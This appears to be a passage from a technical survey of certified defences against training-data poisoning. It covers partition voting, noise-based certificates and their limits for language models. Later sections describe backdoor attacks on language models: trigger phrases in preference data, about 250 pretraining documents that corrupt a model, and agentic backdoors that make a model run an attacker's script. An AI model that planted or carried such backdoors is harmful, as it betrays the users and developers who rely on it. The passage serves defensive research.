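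answers = ⌊ε² / (8 × ε′² × ln(1/δ))⌋

Here δ is a small probability that the privacy limit fails. With ε at 0.5, the largest value the theorem allows, ε′ at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, the company can give 22 answers. The votes would also be so noisy that, with a standard method of randomising them, a class that leads its only rival by 100 votes would win only 62 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings.

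Smaller amounts of noise still stopped the attack in practice. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, adding noise during training reduced correct guesses of the shard from 30.3 to 20.5 percent, and the effect on the targeted models was no longer statistically detectable. But the ensemble's accuracy fell from 57.2 to 48.4 percent, which is a large loss for hiding the split. The experiment also doesn't rule out a better attack.

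### What carries over to poisoning

A random split is no longer random to an attacker who can see its effects. The estimate of 360 poisoned examples assumes that the attacker learns nothing about the split while they can still change the data. If they can watch the models, withdraw examples and submit more, they may need fewer.

DPA's certificate doesn't depend on that assumption because it holds for each split separately, while SISA's guarantee is about the whole distribution of random splits. The attack on the memorising models deletes about two-thirds of the data, far more than any certificate covers.

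Also, the attack on neural networks guesses where existing examples are. A poisoner wants to know where a new example will go, and a strong keyed hash still hides that.

Guessing which partition existing examples are in does help an attacker decide which of their own to withdraw. If they keep only the examples that seem to be in a chosen partition, and guess as accurately as on CIFAR-10, about 30 percent of those they keep will be in it, compared with 17 percent by chance. Mislabeled poison might be easier to locate than ordinary images, since a model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it has trained on that example.

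Deletion can also be an attack. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that requests chosen in response to the model's changes can do more than requests fixed in advance. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), an attacker deletes their own records to learn about other people's.

### An attacker who watches the sample form

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies an attacker who sees a random sample as it grows. The attacker submits data one item at a time, and sees whether a fresh random draw put each item in the sample before choosing the next. This resembles a partition whose contents leak, because randomly assigning data to k partitions makes each one a random sample of about 1/k of the data.

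Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker submits 0.5 first. If 0.5 enters the sample, the attacker next submits 0.75, and if not, 0.25. The attacker always chooses a number above every number in the sample and below every number left out. The sample therefore ends up consisting of the smallest numbers submitted, without the attacker having to predict any draw.

This attack needs ever more decimal places, so it fails when there are too few possible values. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call a sample representative if, for every range on a given list, the share of items in that range is within ε of its share in the full data. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ for a sample of fixed size, it is enough that:

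sample size ≥ 2 × [ln(number of ranges) + ln(2/δ)] / ε²

If the attacker must choose all the data in advance, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of ranges, with a different constant in front. Suppose the items are 32-bit whole numbers and each range contains all values up to some limit. The VC dimension is then 1, while the logarithm is about 22. With ε at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, a sample of about 5,500 is enough against an attacker who watches, and about 1,060 is enough for one range fixed in advance.

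Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that some increase is unavoidable, because an attacker can defeat much smaller samples. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Littlestone dimension determines whether a large enough sample can be safe. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner by choosing examples one at a time, even when some hypothesis is always right. For the ranges above, it is 32 with 32-bit numbers but infinite with unlimited decimal places.

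The formula is little help for images. If there were one range for every possible CIFAR-10 image, the logarithm would be about 17,000 and the sample would need 3.4 million images, 68 times the size of the training set. However, the attacker in this theory supplies all the data, whereas a poisoner who adds 60 examples to a partition of 1,000 can change the share in any range by at most about 6 percentage points.

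### A new key for every training run

If the defender draws a new key for each training run after that run's data are final, the assignment becomes unpredictable again. The attacker can't use the old key, or anything learned about the old partitions, to aim new poison. Chakraborty and colleagues note that changing a hash function can take a running service offline. A defender can avoid this by keeping the old ensemble in use while the new one trains.

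Changing the key requires retraining every base model. With 50 partitions, a new key moves about 98 percent of the examples, so no old model matches its new partition. The new key also makes the model copies that SISA saves between slices useless. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as by retraining from scratch, a speedup that a new key would eliminate.

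The extra retraining is small if an update would affect most partitions anyway. According to *IDSISA* (2026), a typical deletion request forces SISA to retrain eight or nine of ten shards when the split is random. A request covering 20 randomly placed examples would affect about that many. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three deletion requests per shard. A spam filter that adds thousands of emails a month to 50 partitions has to update every model anyway, though with a new key it can't continue training from the old models.

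*IDSISA* reduces the number of affected shards to four or five by assigning examples partly by their influence on the model. Such a rule would invalidate DPA's certificate, because an example's influence, and so its partition, depends on the rest of the training data.

It takes less work to leave existing examples where they are and choose a partition for each new one by a fresh random draw, as SISA does in Gupta and colleagues' version. Nobody can predict the draw, even with a full list of earlier assignments, and exact copies of an example scatter across partitions. The defender has to store every assignment, because it can't be recomputed from a key. The draws also can't come in order from one seeded generator, because inserting an example would shift all the later draws.

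Changing the key has another disadvantage if old poison stays in the data, because each new key redistributes the poisoned examples and gives the attack another chance to succeed. Suppose there are 300 poisoned examples, it takes ten of them to change one model's vote, and the clean vote stays near 30 to 20. For any one key, the chance of changing at least six of the 30 leading votes, enough to reverse the result, is only 3 or 4 percent. Over 20 training runs, each with a new key, the chance that this happens at least once is about 50 percent.

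## How many partitions are worth having, and at what cost?

With k partitions, DPA's certificate is about k/2 times the top class's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the votes. Adding partitions raises k but leaves each base model less data, so the models make more mistakes and the lead shrinks. Doubling k enlarges the certificate only if the lead falls by less than half.

Levine and Feizi's results show that adding partitions can raise or lower the median certificate. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions multiplied the votes by 2.5 and cut the median lead from about 75 to 34 percent, a factor of 2.2, so the median certificate rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions multiplied the votes by five but cut the lead from about 36 to 4 percent, a factor of about nine, so the median certificate shrank.

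No single number of partitions, k, is best for every input. Suppose that going from 50 partitions to 250 reduces the lead from 90 to 80 percent for an easy photograph and from 30 to 2 percent for a difficult one. The easy photograph's certificate then rises from 22 to 100, while the difficult one's falls from 7 to 2. The choice of k therefore depends on how large a poisoning budget the defender is worried about.

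A defender can estimate the leads in advance by training a few models on trusted samples of different sizes. Choosing k based on results from untrusted data would cause the joint-tuning leak described earlier.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to predict a given input accurately. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit would be around 100, but the conjecture leaves the constant factor open, so it might be 30 or 300.

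More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner's chance of giving that label to the level of guessing, using on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and deletions. Each input has its own n. For example, a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so its n is usually smaller.

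Intuitively, if one example in every n is poisoned, a sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so even the smallest useful sample may not be clean.

DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if its base models are as data-efficient as possible. Splitting 50,000 examples into groups of 500 gives 100 partitions. If the base models are accurate enough to give a lead of 60 percent, the certificate is 30.

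### Where the conjecture holds

Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds for three idealised problems. In the hardest, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs, ten classes and 50,000 training examples. A learner needs about 1,000 examples to have a 63 percent chance of seeing a particular input, so N/n is about 50,000/1,000, or 50.

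The training set contains about 50 copies of that input. Giving them all random labels takes an attacker up to 100 insertions and deletions, and leaves no information about the correct label. With 50 partitions, about 32 of DPA's base models are trained on the input and vote correctly, while the other 18 vote at random. The correct label leads by about 30 votes, so DPA certifies the prediction against about 15 changes. The number of changes that a defence can tolerate is therefore between 15 and 100.

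In the easiest problem, the learner can already sort the inputs into the right groups and only has to learn each group's label. With 100 classes, this takes on the order of 100 examples. The attacker can defeat the learner by swapping the labels of two classes, which affects about 2 percent of the data.

In the third problem, the examples of each class form a round cloud (a Gaussian distribution) around an unknown centre. The bounds depend on a number Δ between 0 and 1, which is small when the test input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own. With C classes, a learner needs at least on the order of C/Δ clean examples, and an attacker who poisons a share of the data on the order of Δ/C can defeat any learner by making the other class's centre appear closer to the test input.

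These two bounds mirror each other, but the first is too low when Δ is small, because telling two heavily overlapping clouds apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples rather than 1/Δ. The proof therefore doesn't establish what happens to inputs near the boundary between two classes.

A biased coin suggests that the conjecture is wrong for such cases. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, a learner that predicts the more common side needs about 1,770 tosses to be right 80 percent of the time. With a million tosses, N/n is about 565, but the attacker has to turn about 10,000 of the roughly 510,000 heads into tails to produce a tie. The gap between the two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor can account for it.

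The coin example also shows that a defender doesn't always need accurate base models. Going from 1,770 tosses per partition to one lowers each model's accuracy from 80 percent to 51 percent, but raises the certificate from about 170 to about 10,000 because there are now a million models.

### Getting more from less data

Base models for images usually need a fair amount of data to be useful. If a better training method achieves the same accuracy with half the data, the defender can double the number of partitions without reducing the lead.

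Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made procedures for altering training images, such as by rotating or recolouring them. On CIFAR-10, base models trained this way needed half as much data to match the accuracy of the original ones. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much. With k increased accordingly, DPA tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy.

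Some of this improvement may come from longer training. The new models made 600 passes through their data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, while the original models made 200. The new models also trained on smaller batches.

One of the two recipes used on CIFAR-10 was also designed for it, which would be another case of joint tuning if the data were untrusted. But a recipe designed for ImageNet worked about as well.

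Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking at the most similar training images, provide another test of the conjecture. In earlier experiments by Jia, Cao and Gong, these classifiers tolerated far more poison than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture is right, they must use a more data-efficient learner, which DPA could use too. Wang and colleagues built such a learner by having each of DPA's base models take a vote among the images in its partition that were within a fixed distance of the test image, and abstain if there were none. With this change, DPA performed about as well as the nearest-neighbour defences. Both methods described the shapes in an image with a fixed formula, which poisoned examples could not affect.

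### Counting the flips each model can withstand

EnsembleCert, described earlier, requires the number of label flips each base model can withstand. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* calculates that number using infinitely wide neural networks, which are mathematically equivalent to simpler methods.

Such a network in effect takes a weighted vote over the training labels. Each example's weight depends on how similar its image is to the test image, as measured by the network. Under the paper's training settings, the weights depend on the images but not the labels, so flipping a label reverses that example's contribution and doesn't change the others.

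Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and seven training examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The total is 8, so the network predicts +1. Flipping the label of one example that contributes 3 lowers the total by 6, to 2. Flipping the label of the other example that contributes 3 lowers it to −4 and changes the prediction. The network can therefore withstand one flip. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first always changes the prediction in the fewest flips, because no other choice of the same number of labels lowers the total more.

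With most other settings, flipping one label would also change the weights of other examples, and finding the best attack would become NP-hard. Even with the favourable settings, the ensemble calculation is not quite exact for more than two classes, because the method can only bound the number of flips needed to move a model to a particular class. In the experiments, the upper and lower bounds were nearly equal.

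### When ten partitions beat a thousand

The number of flips an attacker needs is roughly the number of models to corrupt multiplied by the dose per partition. Suppose there are 50,000 labels, the lead is 60 percent, and changing a model's vote takes flips in 2 percent of its labels. The attacker has to corrupt 30 percent of the models to produce a tie:

| Partitions | Models to corrupt | Flips per model | Total flips |
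|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |

Up to 1,000 partitions, adding more doesn't change the total number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, because the number needed to corrupt each model falls as fast as the number of models rises. Beyond 1,000, the number per model can't fall any further, so adding partitions raises the total. In practice, more partitions would also reduce the winning answer's lead in the vote.

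The effect of adding partitions depended mainly on regularisation, which is how strongly training discourages a model from fitting individual labels. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change even a model trained on a large partition, and the median certificate on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to k. With strong regularisation, the dose fell faster than the number of models rose, which explains the drop on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, from 219 flips with 10 partitions to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200. With a different training objective, the CIFAR-10 median stayed nearly constant until the dose reached one.

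These figures compare ensembles of the same kind of base model, and other ensembles have had larger certificates with many partitions. Levine and Feizi's label-flipping defence, which used the same SimCLR features and plain vote counting, had a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, compared with 219 for EnsembleCert. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, its median was 485, compared with 356. The comparison favours EnsembleCert, because EnsembleCert's medians leave out images that the ensemble misclassifies.

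The strongly regularised models were evidently much weaker. With 1,000 partitions, where one flip was enough to change a vote, their median of 173 corresponds to a lead of about 35 percent, compared with about 78 percent for Levine and Feizi's median. A defender worried about label flips therefore still has good reason to use many partitions if each base model can learn from a few labels.

Not partitioning the data can help against an attacker who can change many labels. On CIFAR-10, a single infinitely wide network still had some certified accuracy against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 percent of the total. A vote among 1,000 models could certify against at most half that many.

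The method has so far been used only against label flips. Using it against altered images would require calculating how many altered examples each base model can withstand, and nobody has an efficient way to do that. For a network of finite width, the result is also only an approximation. The difference in output shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. The paper's looser bounds for finite linear networks still certified substantially more than vote counting did. The calculation was so slow that the tests covered only CIFAR-10 with a small number of partitions.

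### Training, storage and inference

Splitting the data hardly changes the total amount of training. Each example trains only one base model, so if each base model makes as many passes through its data as a single model of the same size would make through the full dataset, the ensemble processes the same number of examples. The base models can also train in parallel on different machines.

Splitting can even reduce computation for methods that compare every pair of training examples, such as the regression version of EnsembleCert's infinitely wide networks. The table of comparisons for 50,000 examples has 2.5 billion entries, while the tables for ten partitions of 5,000 have 250 million in total. EnsembleCert's experiments therefore used regression without partitions only on the small task of telling the digit 1 from 7.

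The storage and computation needed for prediction grow with the number of partitions, k. For example, a network with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, so a thousand of them take up about 4 gigabytes, and the service has to run all thousand for every prediction. Smaller networks would reduce both storage and computation but might be less accurate.

Sharing one feature extractor takes much less computation, but the defender must be able to trust the data it learned from. For each input, the large network runs once, followed by a thousand small classifiers. With 512 features and ten classes, each classifier has about 5,000 parameters, for a total of about 5 million.

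The methods that improve on DPA need more computation. Overlapping subsets multiply the amount of training, as described earlier, and the AutoAugment models made three to five times as many passes through their data. Counting votes takes almost no time, but EnsembleCert's certificates are slow to compute. On CIFAR-10, they took an average of about 5 seconds per test image with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500. At those speeds, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 14 hours with 50 partitions and nearly two weeks with 500.

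### Following every possible training run

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model trained on all the data. Their method keeps track of a range for each parameter that includes every value the attacker could cause it to take:

1. Before training, each parameter has a known value, so its range is a single point.
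2. For each batch of examples, the method bounds every example's gradient, which is the adjustment that the example calls for. These bounds allow for poison in the current batch and for the effects of earlier poison on the parameters.
3. It assumes that the attacker poisons the worst examples in the batch, up to the poisoning budget, and widens each parameter's range accordingly.
4. After training, it checks whether any parameters within the ranges could give the attacker the result they want.

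Suppose training limits every gradient to between −1 and 1. Altering one example in a batch of ten can change the average gradient by at most 0.2. If each step moves the parameter by a tenth of the average gradient, the parameter can be off by 0.02 after one step and by 1 after 50, even without counting how earlier errors change later gradients.

The method covers attacks that alter a limited number of examples by a limited amount. It also covers insertions and deletions, but only if the developer clips (limits) the gradients during training, as in the example. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. The method can be applied to indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

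The ranges tend to be much wider than any real attack could make them, because the method lets the attacker reuse the whole budget in every batch. It also picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the bounds can become useless after a few training steps, especially with many classes, and tests have covered only small networks.

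That paper compared the method with its own certificate for a single, infinitely wide network, using label flips on CIFAR-10. The single network had consistently higher certified accuracy. Both methods used the same SimCLR features, but they certified different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the bounds.

### Sampling and adding noise

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with random noise. They draw a random sample of the training data, add noise to the images and sometimes the labels, train a model on the result, and classify a noisy copy of the test image. They repeat this many times and take a vote. The method does not use disjoint partitions, but it still requires training many models. The experiments used 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

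The attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and add a trigger to the test image, but can't insert or delete examples. If the alterations are small compared with the noise, the noisy training sets look much the same with and without the poison. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and a bound on it limits how far the vote can move.

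One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If 1 percent of the training examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random draws, about 63 percent of the models train on at least one poisoned example. With plain bagging, we have to assume that every one of those models changes its vote, which could reverse even a unanimous result.

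Now suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker can move each image by a total distance of at most 0.5. A sample with one poisoned image can then change the probability of a given vote by at most 38 percentage points, and a sample with two by at most 52. Averaged over all samples, the limit is about 29 points. The leading class can lose that much and its rival gain as much, so a lead of more than 58 points is safe. A trigger of the same size in the test image raises the average limit to about 50 points, so this measure no longer certifies anything. Other f-divergences can give tighter bounds.

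The noise helps only against small alterations. On MNIST, the certificate was much larger than bagging's when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1, but hardly larger at a distance of 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves an image by 1. Defending against larger alterations would require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

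Rose and Oprea compared their method's protection against backdoors with that of RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling from it. The task was to tell the digit 1 from 7, with changes of up to 1 to both training and test images. Their method kept certified accuracy above 45 percent when 2 percent of the training data was poisoned, while RAB's certificates were useless beyond 0.5 percent. The comparison is fair because it used the same attack for both methods, but the experiments didn't include DPA.

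| Method | Changes to the training data that it covers | Does it cover a trigger in the test image? | Models trained | Is the certificate deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Any insertions and deletions | Not without a new certificate for the altered image | k | Yes |
| EnsembleCert, as tested | Label flips | No | k | Yes, for infinitely wide networks |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Limited alterations, or insertions and deletions with clipping | Yes | One | Yes |
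| Rose and Oprea | Alterations of limited size | Yes, up to a limited size | 1,000 or 10,000 in the experiments | No, it has a small probability of error |

The certified budgets in these experiments can't be ranked because they cover different kinds of changes. An attacker limited to 100 label flips can't alter any images, while DPA's budget of 100 allows the attacker to insert 100 images of any kind. A fair test would use the same dataset, permitted changes and computing power for every method.

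## Does partitioning protect language models?

Partition voting can protect the fine-tuning of a language model against a small number of poisoned examples. So far, the guarantees cover only short stretches of text and assume the base model is trustworthy.

Generating text is harder to protect than classifying images because the output is a sequence. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so if an attacker changes one token, every later token may change too.

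DPA can treat each next token as a vote among roughly 50,000 classes. But the certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, so it doesn't hold if the attacker can change the first. Having each base model write a whole answer and then voting on the answers doesn't work well either. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so 20 models may well write 20 different ones.

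### Stability and validity

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* certifies two properties of generated text, stability and validity. Stability means the attacker can't change any token of the answer. All the base models vote on the next token, the ensemble outputs the winner, and every model continues from it. Each vote has an ordinary DPA certificate, and the smallest one applies to the whole text.

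Suppose three tokens have certificates of 7, 4 and 8, so the phrase has a certificate of 4. An attacker with a budget of 4 can't change the first token, so the unpoisoned models receive the same text as before when they vote on the second. The attacker therefore can't change the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

This argument holds only if every unpoisoned model votes exactly as before. In the experiments, the models chose tokens partly at random, so a guarantee would also require fixing their random seeds.

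Stability is often stricter than necessary, since an answer that begins "To clean" instead of "You should clean" is no more dangerous. Validity requires only that the attacker can't make the ensemble produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, with 12 votes for "Sorry", six for "I" and two for "Sure", and ties go to "Sorry". The attacker can make "I" win by changing four votes, but has to change six to make "Sure" win.

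The paper's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), finds this number by always taking votes from whichever token is currently leading. To check a longer harmful text, the defender gives the models the text's opening words and calculates how many changes would make them produce the next word.

The printed formula seems wrong. It gives the number of votes the harmful token ends up with, which equals the number of changed votes only if the token started with none. For 500 models that vote 300 to 200, it gives 250, although 51 changes are enough. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their validity results are too high wherever some models already voted for the harmful token. The stability results use DPA's formula, so this doesn't affect them.

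### How much text the certificates cover

The stability experiments used three small language models and a public dataset of human preferences, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers split the dataset into 20 partitions and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each partition using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely. The table shows how often the first token was certified and the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer.

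| Model | Vote | First token certified, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 | Certified tokens, budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | DPA | 94.64% | 70.21% | 45.54% | 6.14 | 1.44 |
| OLMo-1B | With run-off | 100% | 96.33% | 62.01% | 8.09 | 3.65 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 86.30% | 45.23% | 9.60% | 5.75 | 1.26 |
| Gemma2-2B | With run-off | 100% | 90.62% | 42.41% | 8.31 | 3.18 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 91.81% | 67.41% | 22.54% | 6.30 | 2.08 |
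| Qwen1.5-4B | With run-off | 100% | 94.79% | 53.86% | 7.96 | 4.52 |

The first token matters because it often determines whether the model refuses a harmful request. But even against a single poisoned example, the best certificates cover only about eight tokens, or half a sentence. The run-off helped far more with language models than with images, probably because the models' first choices are spread over many tokens with similar meanings.

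The validity certificates cover more tokens. TPA certified an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example, and 8 or 9 tokens against nine poisoned examples. A collective version, in which the attacker must target 100 prompts with the same nine poisoned examples, certified an average of at least 21 tokens. All of these figures hold only if the formula was applied correctly.

The largest experiment trained 500 models, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. Its median certificate was 249, or 0.5 percent of the 50,000 training examples. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the models would have to agree almost unanimously on at least half of the requests. But the printed formula would give about 250 whenever all the votes went to the chosen tool and one rival, however they were divided, so the result needs checking.

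The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the base model without fine-tuning. On one GPU, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the rest of the computation, which made the ensemble up to 5.9 times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median certificate fell to 163.

Voting on five-token phrases instead of single tokens also reduces the work of certifying validity by a factor of about five. In tests, later phrases had larger certificates than earlier ones, even though votes on phrases can split among more options. The models tended to give the same stock refusals.

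### An attack on 20 models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* also tests a real backdoor attack. The attacker rewrote the preferred responses in about 10 percent of the preference data so that they mentioned a chosen target: immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt.

The table compares one model trained on all the data with an ensemble of 20. Attack success is how much more often the target appears in answers to triggered prompts than it does with a clean model. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

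| Model | Target | Single model, temperature 0.25 | Ensemble, temperature 0.25 | Single model, temperature 0.8 | Ensemble, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 9.08% | 0.00% | 15.7% | 0.00% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% | 47.0% | 1.86% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% | 37.1% | 2.97% |
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 1.33% | 0.29% | 3.34% | 0.44% |
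| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 3.57% | 0.96% | 5.87% | 1.56% |
| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 4.53% | 0.37% | 8.40% | 0.89% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% | 13.3% | 1.11% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% | 40.5% | 2.90% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 26.8% | 1.41% | 32.3% | 1.48% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 8.87% | 0.29% | 11.9% | 0.22% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 24.1% | 1.63% | 31.1% | 1.93% |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons. The certificates can't explain this, because a vote among 20 models can certify robustness to at most 10 altered examples, and the attacker altered far more. The poison was spread over the whole dataset, so about 10 percent of every partition was poisoned.

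One likely reason is that poisoned models mention the target at different points in an answer. If each one mentions Tesla in a different sentence, "Tesla" never wins the vote on any single token. An attacker could probably get around this by always putting the target in the same place, such as the first word.

Another possible reason is that the base models learned less from the poison. To keep the total training equal, each trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. The listed settings include a warm-up of 100 steps, during which the learning rate rises gradually. If the base models used it too, they spent 40 percent of their training below the full learning rate, compared with 2 percent for the single model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest learning rate they tried, they needed 20 poisoned examples for 80 percent success, but at a sixteenth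 of that rate they needed 90.

The experiment didn't include an attack on one base model alone, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the vote and how much from the shorter training. It also didn't measure whether the ensemble's answers were as good as the single model's.

The attack did not use the split. An attacker who knew the assignment rule could have put the same amount of poison into 11 of the 20 partitions, enough for a majority, and poisoned about 18 percent of each instead of 10.

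### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model at every size they tested. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A developer can use this finding as a starting point for estimating how many documents it takes to corrupt each partition.

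The researchers trained 72 models, with three runs for each combination of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. They compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

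Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch languages at least 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

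*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the tested models were much smaller than the most advanced ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support for the first objection. They tried to train a computer-operating model to download and run an attacker's script whenever it saw a trigger. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded after the usual further training, at any of three model sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

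More poisoned documents made the attack more effective, but not consistently. With 50,000 of them, a model of 1.7 billion parameters ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 20.8 percent of prompts, compared with 0.8 percent for a model of 4 billion parameters. The larger model also had 2.5 times as much training data, so the poison made up a smaller share of it. But each result came from a single run, and results elsewhere in the study varied widely between runs, so this comparison can't show whether the share matters.

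Clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt in the training data included the name Michael. The model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists without that name to the training data, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael.

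Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether German is linked to the name or to the task of listing numbers. The clean examples use the same task without the name or the German influence, so the model learns to connect German with the name. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and absent when all of them were. An attacker who fills a partition with poison may therefore do worse than one who leaves enough clean data for contrast.

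The poisoned share of the training data seems to matter more for a model's general quality than for backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of that share.

### What 250 documents per partition would mean

The figures here are inferences, not experimental results. They assume that 250 documents are enough to control one model's vote, as they were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

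Suppose a developer splits 260 billion tokens, the amount that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, into 20 partitions of 13 billion. That is within the range of 6 to 260 billion in which they tested the 250 documents. Suppose also that all 20 models agree on the next token and that ties go to it, so the attacker has to capture 11 of them:

| Defence | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
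| A single model | 250 |
| 20 partitions, attacker knows the assignment rule | 2,750 |
| 20 partitions, attacker doesn't know it | About 5,000 |

When the training data is split, an attacker needs 11 times as much poisoned data if the splitting rule is public and about 20 times as much if it is secret.

Even 5,000 documents would be only about 0.003 percent of the training data. The Wikipedia attack described earlier could have reached far more than 5,000 articles.

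The attacker needs fewer documents when the clean models disagree. If their 20 votes split 6, 5, 5 and 4 among four possible tokens, capturing five well-chosen models is enough, which takes 1,250 documents. Such disagreement is likely to be common in open-ended text, where several next words are equally good.

Gibberish would be a poor choice for attacking a vote because models that output random tokens almost never choose the same one. Two clean models that agree could therefore outvote 18 poisoned ones. A fixed command or phrase is more dangerous because all the poisoned models vote for the same tokens. But the failed attacks by Hu and colleagues suggest that such behaviour may need many more documents per model.

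### Separate pre-training or a shared base

Splitting the pre-training data reduces capability but does not require more computation. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a partition of 13 billion tokens suits a model of about 650 million parameters. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training 20 such models would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to train one model of 13 billion parameters on all the data. But each model in the ensemble would be small, and voting is unlikely to give the ensemble knowledge or skills that most of its members lack.

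Fine-tuning copies of a shared base model avoids most of this loss. It also takes little compute if the defender uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the base unchanged. The 500 tool-choosing models took less than two hours to train and deploy on one GPU. All the certified experiments on generated text used a shared base.

However, every copy can inherit a backdoor from a poisoned base model, and the certificate doesn't cover this. The attacker again needs to corrupt only one model, and 250 documents might be enough for a simple backdoor. If all 20 copies then vote for the attacker's text, the certificate will be as large as possible because the vote is unanimous.

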